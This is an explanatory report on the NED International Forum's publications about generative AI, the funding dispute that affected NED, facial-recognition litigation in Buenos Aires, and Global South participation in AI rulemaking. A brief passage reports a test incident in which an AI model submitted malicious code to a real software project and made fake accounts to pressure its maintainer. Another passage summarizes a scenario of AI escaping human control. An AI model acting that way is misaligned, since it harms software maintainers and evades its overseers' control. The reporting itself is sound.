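# The International Forum for Democratic Studies on generative AI and democratic rules for AI

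## The Forum and its publications on AI since 2023

The National Endowment for Democracy (NED) is a US foundation that makes grants to activists, civic groups and independent media in other countries. It is a private nonprofit, but Congress founded it by statute and pays for most of its work. According to NED's *Complaint* (2025) against the US government, the law requires that NED receive a grant every year through the State Department, and Congress sets the amount in its annual spending bills. NED therefore depends on Congress to approve the money each year and on the executive branch to pass it on.

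The International Forum for Democratic Studies (the Forum) is the research and fellowship centre of the National Endowment for Democracy (NED). According to NED's *About the International Forum for Democratic Studies*, its staff publish reports and commentary, hold events and host visiting activists and scholars, including more than 400 in the main fellowship program over the past two decades. Beth Kerley, who has a doctorate in history from Harvard and formerly worked on the *Journal of Democracy*, manages the research on emerging technology. The staff page still listed her as a senior program officer in October 2026. Much of her work is editorial, and Tech Policy Press' *Beth Kerley* describes her as both an editor of the Forum's technology series and a contributor to it. Most of the positions in that series belong to outside authors or people who spoke at the Forum's workshops, not to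 NED.

### The publications in order

The Forum first approached AI through surveillance. Between June 2022 and March 2023 it published collections on AI surveillance, "smart cities" and the digitalization of government. That October, Kerley (2023) broadened the subject in *Setting Democratic Ground Rules for AI*, asking how civil society can promote ways of governing AI that respect democratic principles and are developed through democratic procedures. She focused mainly on facial recognition, predictive policing and software that assesses claims for social benefits, and the remedies ranged from audits and impact assessments to binding law. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, was already prominent, but Kerley noted that its effects on public information fell largely outside the discussion.

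The Forum addressed that omission eight months later. Saab (2024), in *Manufacturing Deceit*, examined how generative AI helps authoritarians spread harmful narratives and how civil society organizations use the same tools to counter them. Beatriz Saab works at Democracy Reporting International, a group that supports democratic institutions. The National Endowment for Democracy released the report on 18 June 2024, in a year with more than fifty national elections. Engelken (2024), in *Digital Directions*, summarized the report in the July issue of the Forum's bimonthly newsletter, which led with Saab's conclusion that authoritarian powers were already experimenting with the technology.

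In October 2024 the Forum's emphasis shifted from defending democracy against AI to using AI to support it. *Leveraging AI for Democracy* (Kerley, Campagnucci and Miller, 2024) examines what it would take for AI to benefit democracy, on the premise that companies do not design commercial tools for civic purposes. Kerley wrote the overview, Fernanda Campagnucci wrote about Open Knowledge Brasil's work on public records, and Carl Miller of the British think tank Demos wrote about AI in public deliberation.

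Valentin Weber's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (2025) examines how China's development of new technologies could strengthen repression at home and spread it abroad. It covers AI surveillance, including "city brains" that merge a city's data streams; brain-computer interfaces and virtual reality, whose data may reveal a person's mental state; quantum computers that could one day break present-day encryption; and a central-bank digital currency that would let the state watch and control purchases. Weber recommends that democracies and civil society track the spread of Chinese systems on a shared platform, set rules for data about the brain and body, keep AI systems transparent, and support technologies that preserve privacy. Weber also urges governments to slow China's progress towards code-breaking quantum computers and to refuse to put backdoors in their own encryption. Civil society groups,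 in Weber's view, should move to quantum-resistant encryption, and both they and governments should take a larger part in the bodies that write technical standards.

The warning assumes that other states can adopt China's methods, which some analysts have disputed. In 2019 Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole argued that most regimes could not afford the surveillance equipment at scale and would find it cheaper to copy Russia's reliance on law and intimidation. Weber answers the cost objection well, pointing out that Zimbabwe and Uganda bought such equipment, that Ecuador paid for its equipment with oil, and that Chinese vendors and state lenders offer free trials, subsidies and credit. The political scientist Minxin Pei raised a harder objection, that China's system depends less on machines than on a vast organization of police and informers, which few states can reproduce. Weber replies that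 other autocracies have had large security services too. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, whereas China a decade ago had roughly one uniformed officer for every 700.

A large police force isn't necessarily competent, though, so the figures are weak evidence that Iran or Venezuela could run a system that combines data on a whole population. Weber has better evidence on training. In Zambia, Huawei engineers helped officials get into opposition politicians' phones after the officials had failed to do so themselves. Weber concedes that such help may not make up for a weak security apparatus, and argues more modestly that a government can discourage protest without matching China. That claim is plausible for cameras and phone-hacking, which governments already buy. The report's claims about brain data and quantum code-breaking are forecasts, and even for the digital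 currency, Weber expects foreign uptake only if China can offer people practical reasons to use it.

*Digital Directions* appears to have given way to a Substack newsletter, *Democracy's Horizons*, which promises to help readers anticipate "emerging challenges". The Forum's director uses it to preview longer work. Sheives's *Defeating Authoritarianism Between and Through Elections* mentions AI-generated news and audio deepfakes aimed at Moldovan elections, but only as one item in a list that also includes bribery in Angola.

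AI has a similar place in the Forum's 2026 reports. *Testing the Limits*, published in July by Sheives, Cooley and colleagues, treats it as one of several instruments that China and Russia use to reach across borders. In the chapter on China, Caroline Costello and William Nee cite OpenAI's disclosures that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to plan and document smear campaigns against Beijing's critics. The National Endowment for Democracy's essay series *The Fundamental Freedoms Today*, which began in September 2026, mentions the "AI era" in its introduction and includes a piece by Shanthi Kalathil on petitioning governments that have moved their services online.

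Kerley moderated a panel on Chinese censorship after Weber's report came out. According to a summary by the National Endowment for Democracy, the editor Xiao Qiang argued there that Chinese developers train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, on data with sensitive topics removed and propaganda added. Such a model supplies the approved answer as well as blocking the forbidden one. The panel also raised the possibility that such text spreads on the open internet and ends up in the training data of models built elsewhere. The summary gives no measurements to support the experts' remarks. The panel reflects a shift in the Forum's work, which in 2023 and 2024 was mostly about what civil society could demand of AI or do with it, and has more recently focused on what authoritarian states do with it.

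### The Buenos Aires workshop as evidence

The 2023 report, the fullest statement of the Forum's contributors on rules for AI, is based on a private workshop that the Forum held in Buenos Aires on 11 and 12 May 2023, hosted by the Argentine fact-checking group Chequeado. About forty people took part, most of them living in Latin America. They came from digital rights and open data organizations, universities and, in a few cases, private companies. They discussed gaps in knowledge, privacy, bias, explainability (how far people can be told why a system reached a given result) and the AI tools that democratic groups might build for themselves. Kerley, then a program officer, compiled the main points.

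Kerley notes that the points come from the participants but do not necessarily reflect a consensus among them, and that readers should not take them as official positions of the Forum or of NED. The text includes some differences of opinion. For example, Kerley records that closed models concentrate power in a few companies, while open ones are easier to use for hate speech, and she treats disagreement on the matter as legitimate.

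A meeting like this is good evidence of what practitioners worry about and what they have tried. Participants had litigated against facial recognition, searched procurement records and trained officials, and they could describe obstacles an outsider would hardly guess, such as vendors who avoid public purchasing rules by offering governments free trials. The Latin American majority is also an advantage, because participants could describe how systems designed elsewhere behave where the data, languages and institutions differ.

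It is much weaker evidence of how common these problems are. One participant described a delivery worker who was penalized by an algorithmic management tool for stopping in an accident. The story shows that this can happen, and why an appeal is difficult when no human makes the decision, but not how often it happens. Kerley attributes views to "one participant", "several" or "many" without giving a count, and because the meeting was private, nobody outside it can check the weighting. The endnotes do not provide that check, because she offers them as further reading and warns that they are not necessarily the sources speakers relied on.

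The same caution applies to remedies. Participants recommended audits, impact assessments and early consultation with the communities that a system will affect, but the workshop did not compare agencies that had adopted these measures with agencies that had not. Finding out whether impact assessments reduce harm would take evidence from the places that require them.

The selection of participants also matters. They came largely from civil society, were invited by a foundation that funds civil society, and concluded that civil society should have a larger role. The conclusion may still be right, and some participants recognized the problem, complaining that technology funders' preferred narratives limit the range of views within their own field. Companies and public agencies, which the participants criticized freely, had little chance to reply. The report is best read as an informed list of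 hypotheses and tactics.

### The funding cutoff of 2025 and its aftermath

The US government's treatment of NED has since raised questions about the Forum's future. According to NED's complaint, the Trump administration denied it access to money that Congress had appropriated, starting on 22 January 2025. NED sued on 5 March. WBHM's *Democracy-promoting organization sues the Trump administration over withheld funds* reported that nearly $240 million was in dispute and that NED officials said the halt had forced them to furlough 75 percent of the staff. Five days after NED sued, the State Department began to restore the money, a step NED welcomed in *NED Welcomes State Department’s Initial Steps Towards Restoring Funding* (2025). The government released about $97 million.

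NED alleged in an amended complaint that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that releases appropriated money, then asked for extra documents before NED could draw on its grant, and on 31 March released only part of the year's appropriation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *National Endowment for Democracy v. United States of America*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by August the administration was withholding as much as $95 million of the $315 million for fiscal 2025.

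On 11 August Judge Dabney Friedrich, a Trump appointee, ordered the government to stop interfering with the 2025 funds. She found that NED would probably win its case, because the statute requires the government to fund NED and does not let officials withhold money from projects that do not match their priorities. In a passage quoted by Law & Crime, she wrote that the evidence left "little doubt" about motive. The budget director had urged the Senate to defund NED over its alleged support for media critical of the president. The judge's order is a preliminary injunction, which protects NED while the case continues. The government appealed in October, and in January 2026 the appeals court put the appeal on hold until the lower court finishes.

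Congress, meanwhile, continued to fund NED, providing about $105 million in a stopgap law of November 2025 and then a full $315 million for fiscal 2026 on 3 February 2026. Some Republicans wanted to end the funding, but members of both parties on the responsible House subcommittee defended NED at a hearing that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Spending Panel Defends International Aid Agency Targeted by GOP* (2026). NED soon returned to court, alleging that the administration had failed to release the $105 million. It asked for a second injunction on 9 March and withdrew the request on 31 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse gives no reason for the withdrawal and does not record whether NED received the 2026 money. In May the government moved to dismiss the whole case, and as of 29 October 2026 the docket showed no ruling on that motion.

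Friedrich found that, because of the cutoff, NED had lost essential personnel and could not meet its obligations to grantees. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Preliminary Injunction Prohibits Federal Government from Withholding Funding* quotes her on the programs NED suspended, including election monitoring and help for activists in getting around censorship. The effect on the Forum is harder to establish. NED's dated list of publications has eight entries between mid-September 2024 and 11 February 2025, when Weber's report appeared, and then none until 15 July 2026. This seventeen-month gap began three weeks after the money stopped.

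The timing suggests a connection, but the list doesn't include a reason for the gap, which continued for eleven months after the injunction. The Forum still posted a short piece on Chinese censorship in July 2025 and, between late 2025 and the first half of 2026, held the roundtables that led to *Testing the Limits*. Lost staff and money may explain the pause, and so may the time it takes to prepare a long collaborative report.

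## Transparency and accountability in the use of AI

The Forum's 2023 report begins its case for accountability with the people who choose an AI system's training data and goal, buy the system, or decide to use it in a police station or a benefits office. In a democracy, the public can ask each of them for reasons and can take them to court. Kerley quotes Krzysztof Izdebski of the Stefan Batory Foundation, a Polish civic foundation, as saying, "I reject the notion of responsible or ethical AI." Izdebski argues that responsibility lies with the people and institutions that create a program and put it to use.

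An official who says that "the algorithm" refused a benefit has named nobody the applicant can appeal to. Kerley argues that an agency that cannot explain a decision it made with the help of AI violates the due process that many constitutions already guarantee. Citizens can therefore challenge such decisions without waiting for a law about AI.

Kerley concedes that responsibility is harder to trace when one company builds its product on a general model that another company trained, and that developers often can't explain why a model reached a particular result. A narrower version of the argument still holds, because whoever decided to use the system on people can answer for that decision even if nobody can explain a given output.

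### What has to be open, and what keeps it closed

Kerley asks for openness about the data, contracts, ethical procedures and consultation that preceded a purchase, because publishing source code is not enough. The code of a face-matching program doesn't show whose faces are on the watch list, and only the contract shows what the vendor may do with the images. In Belgrade, activists came to understand the city's Huawei cameras by studying Serbia's wider dealings with China. Kerley also warns against dwelling on the "black box", since people can examine who bought a system and how it affected a neighbourhood even when they can't follow its calculations.

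In practice, much of governments' use of AI stays hidden. Officials often put a vendor's intellectual property ahead of openness, even for sensitive public functions. Chains of resellers obscure who made a product, and free trials leave no tender to inspect. Exemptions for state security weaken privacy law where governments use biometric surveillance and predictive policing. Developers who are allowed to keep their data protection assessments private have little reason to fix the risks they find. Some agencies let companies design the request for proposals or carry out the impact assessment, despite the conflict of interest.

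### The remedies

Access-to-information requests are usually the cheapest tool, but officials decide how much to answer. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) describes four requests to Argentine authorities about surveillance technology. Most replies were partial. The national security ministry cited security grounds for withholding some answers about facial recognition, and treated its monitoring of social media as confidential intelligence work. The city of Buenos Aires would not disclose where its cameras are, so Amnesty and local groups used Google Street View to map those within eight blocks of the National Congress. Amnesty also read procurement records, which show what agencies bought but omit secret purchases.

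Procurement conditions let public bodies set requirements before they commit to a purchase. Kerley's participants suggested that they insist on open-source code that outsiders can audit and that works with other platforms. Governments might also penalize companies whose products support repression abroad. But vendors generally know far more about their products than public bodies do, and a public body without technical staff can't check whether a vendor has kept its promises.

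An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review of the harm a system could do, ideally done before anyone uses it. Participants wanted assessors to involve the people affected, publish the results and repeat the assessment once the system is running. They also stressed that the findings must reach whoever can change or stop the project. Kerley notes that officials often lack the training and money to carry out assessments that the law already requires. Another option is to test a system in a contained "sandbox" and drop it if it can't protect privacy, although the community chosen for the test may not have given meaningful consent.

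Third-party audits, carried out by someone other than the vendor or the buyer, differ greatly in depth, as Abel (2026) explains for the Argentine case in *Controles al reconocimiento facial*. The simplest compare a system's inputs with its outputs, which can expose bias but not its cause. Others examine how the data affect privacy, and the most thorough separate the system's modules and test each one. The deeper audits need the vendor's cooperation, so auditors can find less if the contract doesn't secure it. Civil society groups can do some of this work uninvited, for example by analysing leaked data.

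Public registers of harm collect incidents that would otherwise look like isolated mistakes, but they include only reported incidents. Litigation can force disclosure and set a precedent, and it can rely on existing privacy laws. Several participants nevertheless thought legally binding regulation was critical, because companies can ignore soft law, which consists of guidelines and voluntary commitments that courts don't enforce.

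A binding law may not cover every level of government. A bill on facial recognition in Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados (2025), would apply to national agencies and to companies that develop or sell the technology for them, but to the provinces and the city of Buenos Aires only if they opt in. The bill defines an algorithmic audit as an independent technical evaluation of a system's operation, accuracy, bias and compliance with the rules.

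### Facial recognition in Buenos Aires

Kerley mentions the Buenos Aires lawsuit only briefly, as an example of strategic litigation, but it tests most of these remedies. In 2019 the city government introduced its Fugitive Facial Recognition System. According to Abel, the software took identity numbers from CONARC, the national database of wanted people, and fetched the matching biometric data from the national population registry. It then searched the city's camera feeds for those faces and generated alerts, all without human monitoring. The contractor was Danaide, and Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’s facial recognition system to be examined by court* names NtechLab as the reported supplier of the face-matching technology.

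The wanted list contained many errors that a person would have noticed but the software did not. Brodersen (2025) recalls in *Reconocimiento facial* that police held Guillermo Ibarrola for almost a week in 2019 because he had the same name as a fugitive. Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina’s justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition* cites *Wired*'s count of 140 police checks or arrests that resulted from database errors before the city switched the system off in March 2020, during the pandemic. A flawless face-matching algorithm would not have prevented them, which is a good reason to audit data as well as code. The case also shows that a register may capture little of what went wrong, since AI Incident Database's *Biometric data processing systems* lists only one report for its entry on the system, about the use of children's data.

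The city's deputy head of government, Emmanuel Ferrario, defended the system in a post quoted in El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei*, writing that it had led to the detention of more than 2,000 murderers and rapists. He gave no breakdown, and the total doesn't show how many of those people the police would have found anyway. If the figure is even roughly right, though, switching the system off meant losing a real benefit, which critics of facial recognition need to weigh.

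The Association for Civil Rights (ADC) first sent the city a list of questions, but ADC's *#ConMiCaraNo* (2019) records that the answers did not cover everything it had asked. Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* reports that the Argentine Observatory of Information Rights (ODIA) sued the city in December 2020, joined by other groups. These included the Centre for Legal and Social Studies (CELS) and the Vía Libre Foundation. ODIA used an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting basic rights, to challenge both the ministerial resolution that created the system and the law that later incorporated it.

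The first judge refused to suspend the system while the case went on. ODIA appealed successfully, and Judge Roberto Gallardo ordered the suspension in 2022. In July of that year, La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reported that the courts had sided with the city and removed Gallardo from the case. But on 7 September another judge, Elena Liberatori, declared the system's implementation unconstitutional.

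According to Amnesty International, the lawsuit revealed that the city had retrieved biometric data from the population registry about ten million times for a wanted list of no more than 40,000 people, or at least 250 times for every person on the list. A technical analysis also found that the search engine had been loaded with 15,459 people who were not in CONARC, so no court order authorized the system to look for them. Officials could have looked up the same person repeatedly, so the retrievals may cover fewer than ten million people, but a search for fugitives doesn't explain the number.

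Liberatori struck down the article that had put the facial recognition system into operation without the required safeguards, as Beccar Varela's *Judicial Power of the City of Buenos Aires* (2022) explains, and barred the system's use until oversight mechanisms existed. She did not outlaw facial recognition itself. In 2023 the appeals court rejected challenges by the city and the public prosecutor, according to CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023). The courts wanted an independent audit and a privacy impact assessment before any restart. JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina’s expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control* reports that the city legislature never set up the oversight commission it was supposed to, and that the city ombudsman never filed the required progress reports.

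The audit then stalled. In February 2024, a court kept the system off because the parties could not agree on how to examine it, and told the city and the three groups to work out a framework and budget, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. About a year before Abel's article, the contractor said it could not supply any information because it held only a commercial licence for another company's software. ODIA's president, Tomás Pomar, told Abel that governments that license private software this way lose the ability to audit what they use for public functions.

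Amnesty International still described the system as suspended in August 2026. In October, Abel reported that a court had lifted the suspension on condition that auditors can examine the system, and had barred the vendor from training its AI on the city's camera footage. The type of audit was still undecided, and Abel does not say that the cameras are matching faces again. The city wants a new supplier and has reportedly hired Clearview AI, a US company that built its database from photographs collected online. Judges would request each search profile, whereas the old system loaded the whole wanted list automatically.

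That last change would address the worst abuse the lawsuit uncovered, searches for people no judge had named. But Clearview is a strange choice for a fresh start. Amnesty found that the company had not published a human rights impact assessment, and Clearview did not answer Amnesty's letter.

A ruling against one city also leaves other governments free to buy similar technology. Researchers from Al Sur, a consortium of Latin American organizations, told Brodersen they had counted six active facial-recognition projects in Argentina, up from four in 2021, with more under way in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes. The national government has bought a Clearview licence too. President Javier Milei publicized Gallardo's ruling against the city in 2022, when he was an opposition deputy.

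### Where democratic values conflict

Kerley admits that democratic principles can conflict. Collecting as little data as possible protects privacy, but testing for bias may require sensitive data such as race or gender. The Buenos Aires audit faces this problem, because an auditor can't tell whether the system misidentifies one group more often than another without knowing who belongs to which. Auditors could test the system on a separate sample of volunteers, so that the police never hold the extra data. This would only partly resolve the conflict, because the volunteers may not resemble the people the cameras film.

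People can also use privacy law to keep information secret. Kerley writes that Brazilian officials have used it to resist releasing public information, and that people who help kleptocrats hide money use it to discourage critical reporting.

Concentrated power is a familiar concern in the debate over open and closed models. Kerley adds that smaller developers may have less money to spend on preventing harm. However, a system can be open to inspection without being open to public use. A contract can give an auditor full access to a system that the public cannot download, which is probably the better arrangement for police software.

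Some civil society groups hesitated to assess companies' AI systems because developers had used their involvement to appear legitimate and then disregarded their recommendations. Rules that require companies to consult such groups, but not to respond to them, encourage this. A group that refuses to take part keeps its independence but loses any influence it might have had. The Buenos Aires plaintiffs were in a stronger position after the February 2024 ruling, because the court kept the system off while they and the city had not agreed on how to audit it. Few consulted groups have that leverage, and those without it have good reason to demand at least a published reply to their recommendations before they lend their names.

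### Present harms and runaway AI

Participants at the workshop complained that the media relied on a handful of AI "godfathers" and alternated between consumerism and existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its future. They were concerned that such coverage leaves out less visible harms, such as people avoiding a protest because of the cameras, which make news less easily than a wrongful arrest or a rogue superintelligence. Stories about machines with a will of their own also distract from the officials and companies who make the decisions.

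In October 2023, NED's quarterly, the *Journal of Democracy*, gave serious attention to the more distant dangers of AI in a symposium titled *Will AI End Democracy?* It included an essay on catastrophic risk by Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers often called godfathers of AI. Another contribution, *The Danger of Runaway AI* (Davidson, 2023), argued that extreme harm could come within five to twenty years. In its scenario, developers might build systems that surpass humans at persuasion, strategy, hacking and research, design them to pursue goals autonomously, and accidentally give them the wrong goals. Humans could then lose control of them.

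Davidson wants regulators to address present harms as well, but thinks rules for particular products will miss this danger because it arises from the technology itself, wherever anyone uses it. Davidson therefore proposes safety standards and a government licence for the few companies developing the most advanced AI. Davidson argues that the licence must come before proof of harm, because AI that speeds up AI research could make the danger appear very suddenly.

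The two sides agree on more than the complaint about journalism suggests. Davidson also holds developers responsible, and Izdebski's principle applies to someone who builds a system they can't control. They disagree about which harm deserves scarce attention and whether discussing one crowds out the other. The workshop produced some evidence that it doesn't have to. Activists in Argentina used the publicity around an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development to start conversations with technology researchers.

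Later events have strengthened both cases. Amnesty International interviewed 21 people in Buenos Aires in late 2025 and found that fear of surveillance had led some to avoid protests or censor themselves online. The sample is small and Amnesty drew it partly from activists, but these effects are the diffuse harm that participants said the press overlooked.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with cyber safeguards off, and the institute reported no resulting harm. The incident makes Davidson's worry about unintended goals harder to dismiss as science fiction, though it was far from a loss of control over AI.

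The Buenos Aires case supports Davidson's argument about timing. Nearly six years after ODIA sued, the parties had still not settled how to audit a system that matches faces to a list. If courts and regulators need that long for a fairly simple technology, waiting for visible harm from a much more capable one is a poor plan. The dangers of frontier AI are still no reason to set aside work on police cameras, since a government that cannot audit its own purchases is unlikely to supervise frontier developers well.

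### Audits and binding rules in late 2026

Outside audits are now official policy in the United States, but the underlying commitments are voluntary, which makes them soft law in the participants' sense. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist. The commitments also do not cover police forces that buy facial recognition. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that Congress was considering three major proposals in early December that would let the government block dangerous models, but it had passed none of them.

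The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding suspects in serious crimes. Police who rely on an exception must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and generally get prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Buenos Aires had no comparable checks in operation in 2019. The Act's wider duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for uses such as policing and welfare until as late as December 2027.

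## Global South groups in making rules and building tools

The Forum's authors want groups in the Global South, meaning Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, to have a say in the rules for AI and the means to build or adapt AI systems themselves. Kerley connects the two demands, arguing that a civil society organization (CSO) that can't influence a powerful foreign company can still use its technical skills to find weaknesses in the company's system or build a more inclusive alternative.

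One reason to include these groups is that they know things designers don't. Kerley gives the example of ride-hailing drivers, who experience the app's decisions directly. She accepts that some communities care more about internet access or basic labour rights than about AI. People have also used that reasoning as an excuse for delay. Chair (2026), in *Reframing Impact*, recalls that before the pandemic people laughed at advocates of African-language AI because they thought the continent had to solve digital access first. Linguistic diversity has since become a popular cause, which Chair attributes to companies seeing a market.

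### Who gets to make the rules

Participants at the Forum's 2023 workshop described several ways they had been shut out. Trade negotiations, one of the places where governments discuss AI, do not traditionally include civil society organizations. One participant had trouble getting into policy discussions at a multinational company's distant headquarters. Some "multistakeholder" consultations amounted to inviting academics with unrepresentative views. Participants also said officials overlooked what marginalized groups, such as African diaspora communities, already knew about harm from algorithms.

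Participants mainly proposed that civil society organizations (CSOs) form alliances. Unions have political influence in Latin America, and software already manages many workers. Older human rights groups have government contacts that digital rights groups can use, and independent media were more open than mainstream outlets to sober discussion of AI. No single CSO can follow AI discussions at the United Nations, the OECD, the EU and elsewhere, so Kerley suggests that CSOs share the work. Participants also wanted the people whom an AI system will affect to take part from the design stage, when they can still change it.

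The Global Index on Responsible AI gives a rough measure of how closed AI rulemaking is. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produces the index and summarizes its second edition, released in July 2026, in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The researchers turned international commitments, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the OECD's AI principles, into indicators of policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions. They hired one local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The second edition also separates rules that exist on paper from rules that governments carry out.

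Only 36 of the 135 countries had a working mechanism for CSOs to take part in AI governance, and the researchers found just 31 multistakeholder consultations in the whole record of implementation. Both figures support the participants' complaint. The gap between regions is also large:

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 55 | 27 |
| Average topics covered by national frameworks, first edition | 8.2 | 2.5 |
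| Average topics covered, second edition | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Share of frameworks that are non-binding | 42% | 78% |

Coverage grew faster in the Global South in percentage terms, but the gap still widened, from 5.7 topics to 6.4. Despite these averages, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay all scored higher than the United States and Canada, so a country's region is a poor guide to its rules. The method also has limits, because a single expert can find published policies more easily than informal influence, and a consultation mechanism can operate for years without changing a decision.

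For *AI and Civil Society* (2026), the global civil society alliance CIVICUS surveyed its members and received 293 responses (*Introduction and Methodology*). Only 17 percent of respondents try to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated, while about a third would like to (*Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*). Respondents lacked money and expertise, and many in the Global South also faced travel costs, visa rules and meetings held in English. One group in South Sudan blamed poor connectivity, which makes online attendance a weak substitute for attending in person. A respondent working in Afghanistan stayed out of AI advocacy partly because of security concerns.

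Civil society groups have had some success in sharing the work of attending forums. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and rights groups, supported 52 civil society leaders, mostly from the Global South, to attend India's AI summit in February 2026, according to its *MAP-AI Event Report*. However, Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026) compares global AI summits to trade shows and concludes that groups outside government and industry have had limited power over agendas and outcomes.

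The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance later that year. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions welcomed the Dialogue but complained that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that there were few chances to engage directly with governments. They asked for help with visas, more speaking roles in the plenary, and regional consultations before the next meeting.

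Brazil provides better evidence that coalitions can change rules. CIVICUS reports that civil society organisations there successfully opposed an early AI bill that industry favoured, and that lawmakers took up a more comprehensive one. Lawmakers had not passed the new bill when CIVICUS published its report, and companies were increasing the pressure on them.

Binding rules can also strengthen governments that abuse them. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that India's government, which Verma calls authoritarian, would use new legal powers to surveil and censor, but that leaving companies alone would make them too powerful. CSOs should therefore care as much about who enforces an AI law, and which courts can overrule the enforcer, as about whether one passes. Verma's objection does not refute the workshop participants' case for binding law.

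### Why imported systems fail

AI models learn from records of particular societies, so they often do worse in societies with different people and institutions. One Latin American participant told the 2023 workshop to "beware of datasets designed in the global north." Kerley and colleagues give the example of image generators that show only men as candidates and election officials because the training data left out women in politics.

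About a third of the world's 7,000 languages are African, and many differ in structure from English, as CIVICUS's *African Languages and Natural Language Processing (NLP)* explains. Colonial governments marginalized these languages, and later governments often kept European languages for official use. Developers therefore have little good data to train on, and many also lack computing power. Moderation software misses abuse in local languages and can remove harmless posts by mistake. Even most African civic technology platforms are designed in English or French, according to Good Governance Africa.

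Infrastructure also matters. A watchdog can't use AI to find suspicious contracts if the government doesn't publish them in a usable form, and an automated benefits system that requires a digital ID leaves out people without one.

The Global South supplies much of the labour behind AI. Before a model can learn to recognize hate speech, for example, people usually have to label examples by hand, and technology companies contract out much of this work. Kerley reports that these "crowdworkers", who also moderate content, face low pay, arbitrary management and psychological harm. The Global Center on AI Governance found labour protections related to AI in only 39 countries, and few countries address workers' right to organize.

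### What a small organization can build

Kerley's essay in the October 2024 report begins with Yas Gaspadar, a chatbot. The Belarusian opposition ran it as a "candidate" in the tightly controlled parliamentary elections of February 2024 to mock the lack of choice. Opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya said the regime could not arrest it. That summer, Kenyan protesters built one AI tool that explained an unpopular finance bill and another that covered wrongdoing by politicians.

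A tool that links an official to corruption has to be accurate, unlike a satirical chatbot, and most CSOs are badly placed to build one. A few rich companies train the large models, and governments and corporations hold the big datasets. Kerley considers several ways around this. A CSO can teach its own staff to code, which keeps the work close to its mission, or find partners, though universities may work too slowly for a campaign and companies may want to own the resulting software and data. Groups with strong technical staff can build small tools or fine-tune a public model, which means training it further for a particular task. Others can assemble local datasets.

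Kerley also advises CSOs not to use AI just because it is fashionable. A custom tool for a one-off project can take longer to build than people would need to do the job themselves, and older methods are often good enough. For example, one participant's organization used graph algorithms, which analyse connections in data, to find corruption in public purchasing. Sometimes it is better to build nothing because, as one participant put it, "not everything needs to be a dataset." In 2023 participants had already suggested what to check first, including whether suitable labelled data exist and what harm the system could do.

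The Ash Center's *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025) gives more weight to the risk of delay, arguing that movements that are slow to adopt AI may fall further behind their adversaries. The concern is reasonable, but poorly protected tools are still risky. Of the 230 CIVICUS survey respondents whose organizations use AI, only 38 percent said they had considered and tried to address the ethical and rights issues. Most use it in limited ways, chiefly for research, and just 13 percent of respondents had experience developing their own AI. In *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025), based on 15 interviews, practitioners described a sensible middle course, using AI to produce content and analyse data while keeping people in charge of critical work.

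### Querido Diário

Campagnucci's essay explains what civic AI involves when government data are poor. In 2016, a group of Brazilian civic hackers launched Serenata de Amor, now a project of Open Knowledge Brasil. It compared the expenses of members of Congress with past spending in the same category and flagged unusual claims. People across Brazil wanted to use its open code on their own city governments, but the code needed structured data, arranged in fixed fields as in a spreadsheet, and few cities published any.

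In 2021, Open Knowledge Brasil shifted its focus to Querido Diário ("Dear Diary"), a project that puts the text of official gazettes in an open database. Brazilian municipalities publish new laws, purchases and staff absences in these gazettes, which are mostly long PDF files of free text. The same company may appear under its full name, its trademark or its tax number. Volunteers write scrapers, programs that collect the gazettes and extract their text. Anyone can search the database by keyword, and other software can query it automatically.

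By October 2024 the database covered more than 410 cities, about 7 percent of Brazil's municipalities, with 30 percent of the country's population. Coverage therefore favours large cities, and residents of small towns still have to read the PDFs. The work depends on a community of more than a hundred people, according to mySociety's *Empowering citizens*.

AI has a smaller role in the project than the project's inclusion in a report on AI suggests. Basic scraping and keyword search don't require it. Campagnucci explains that language-processing software can find contracts related to climate change and list the companies named in them. An LLM could also tell a citizen who was hired to clean a river and whether the contract had costly extensions, but Campagnucci presents the LLM uses mostly as possibilities. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Querido diario* states that the project already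 uses AI to classify the gazettes, whereas Open Knowledge Brasil's *Querido Diário* describes classification as an aim and does not mention AI.

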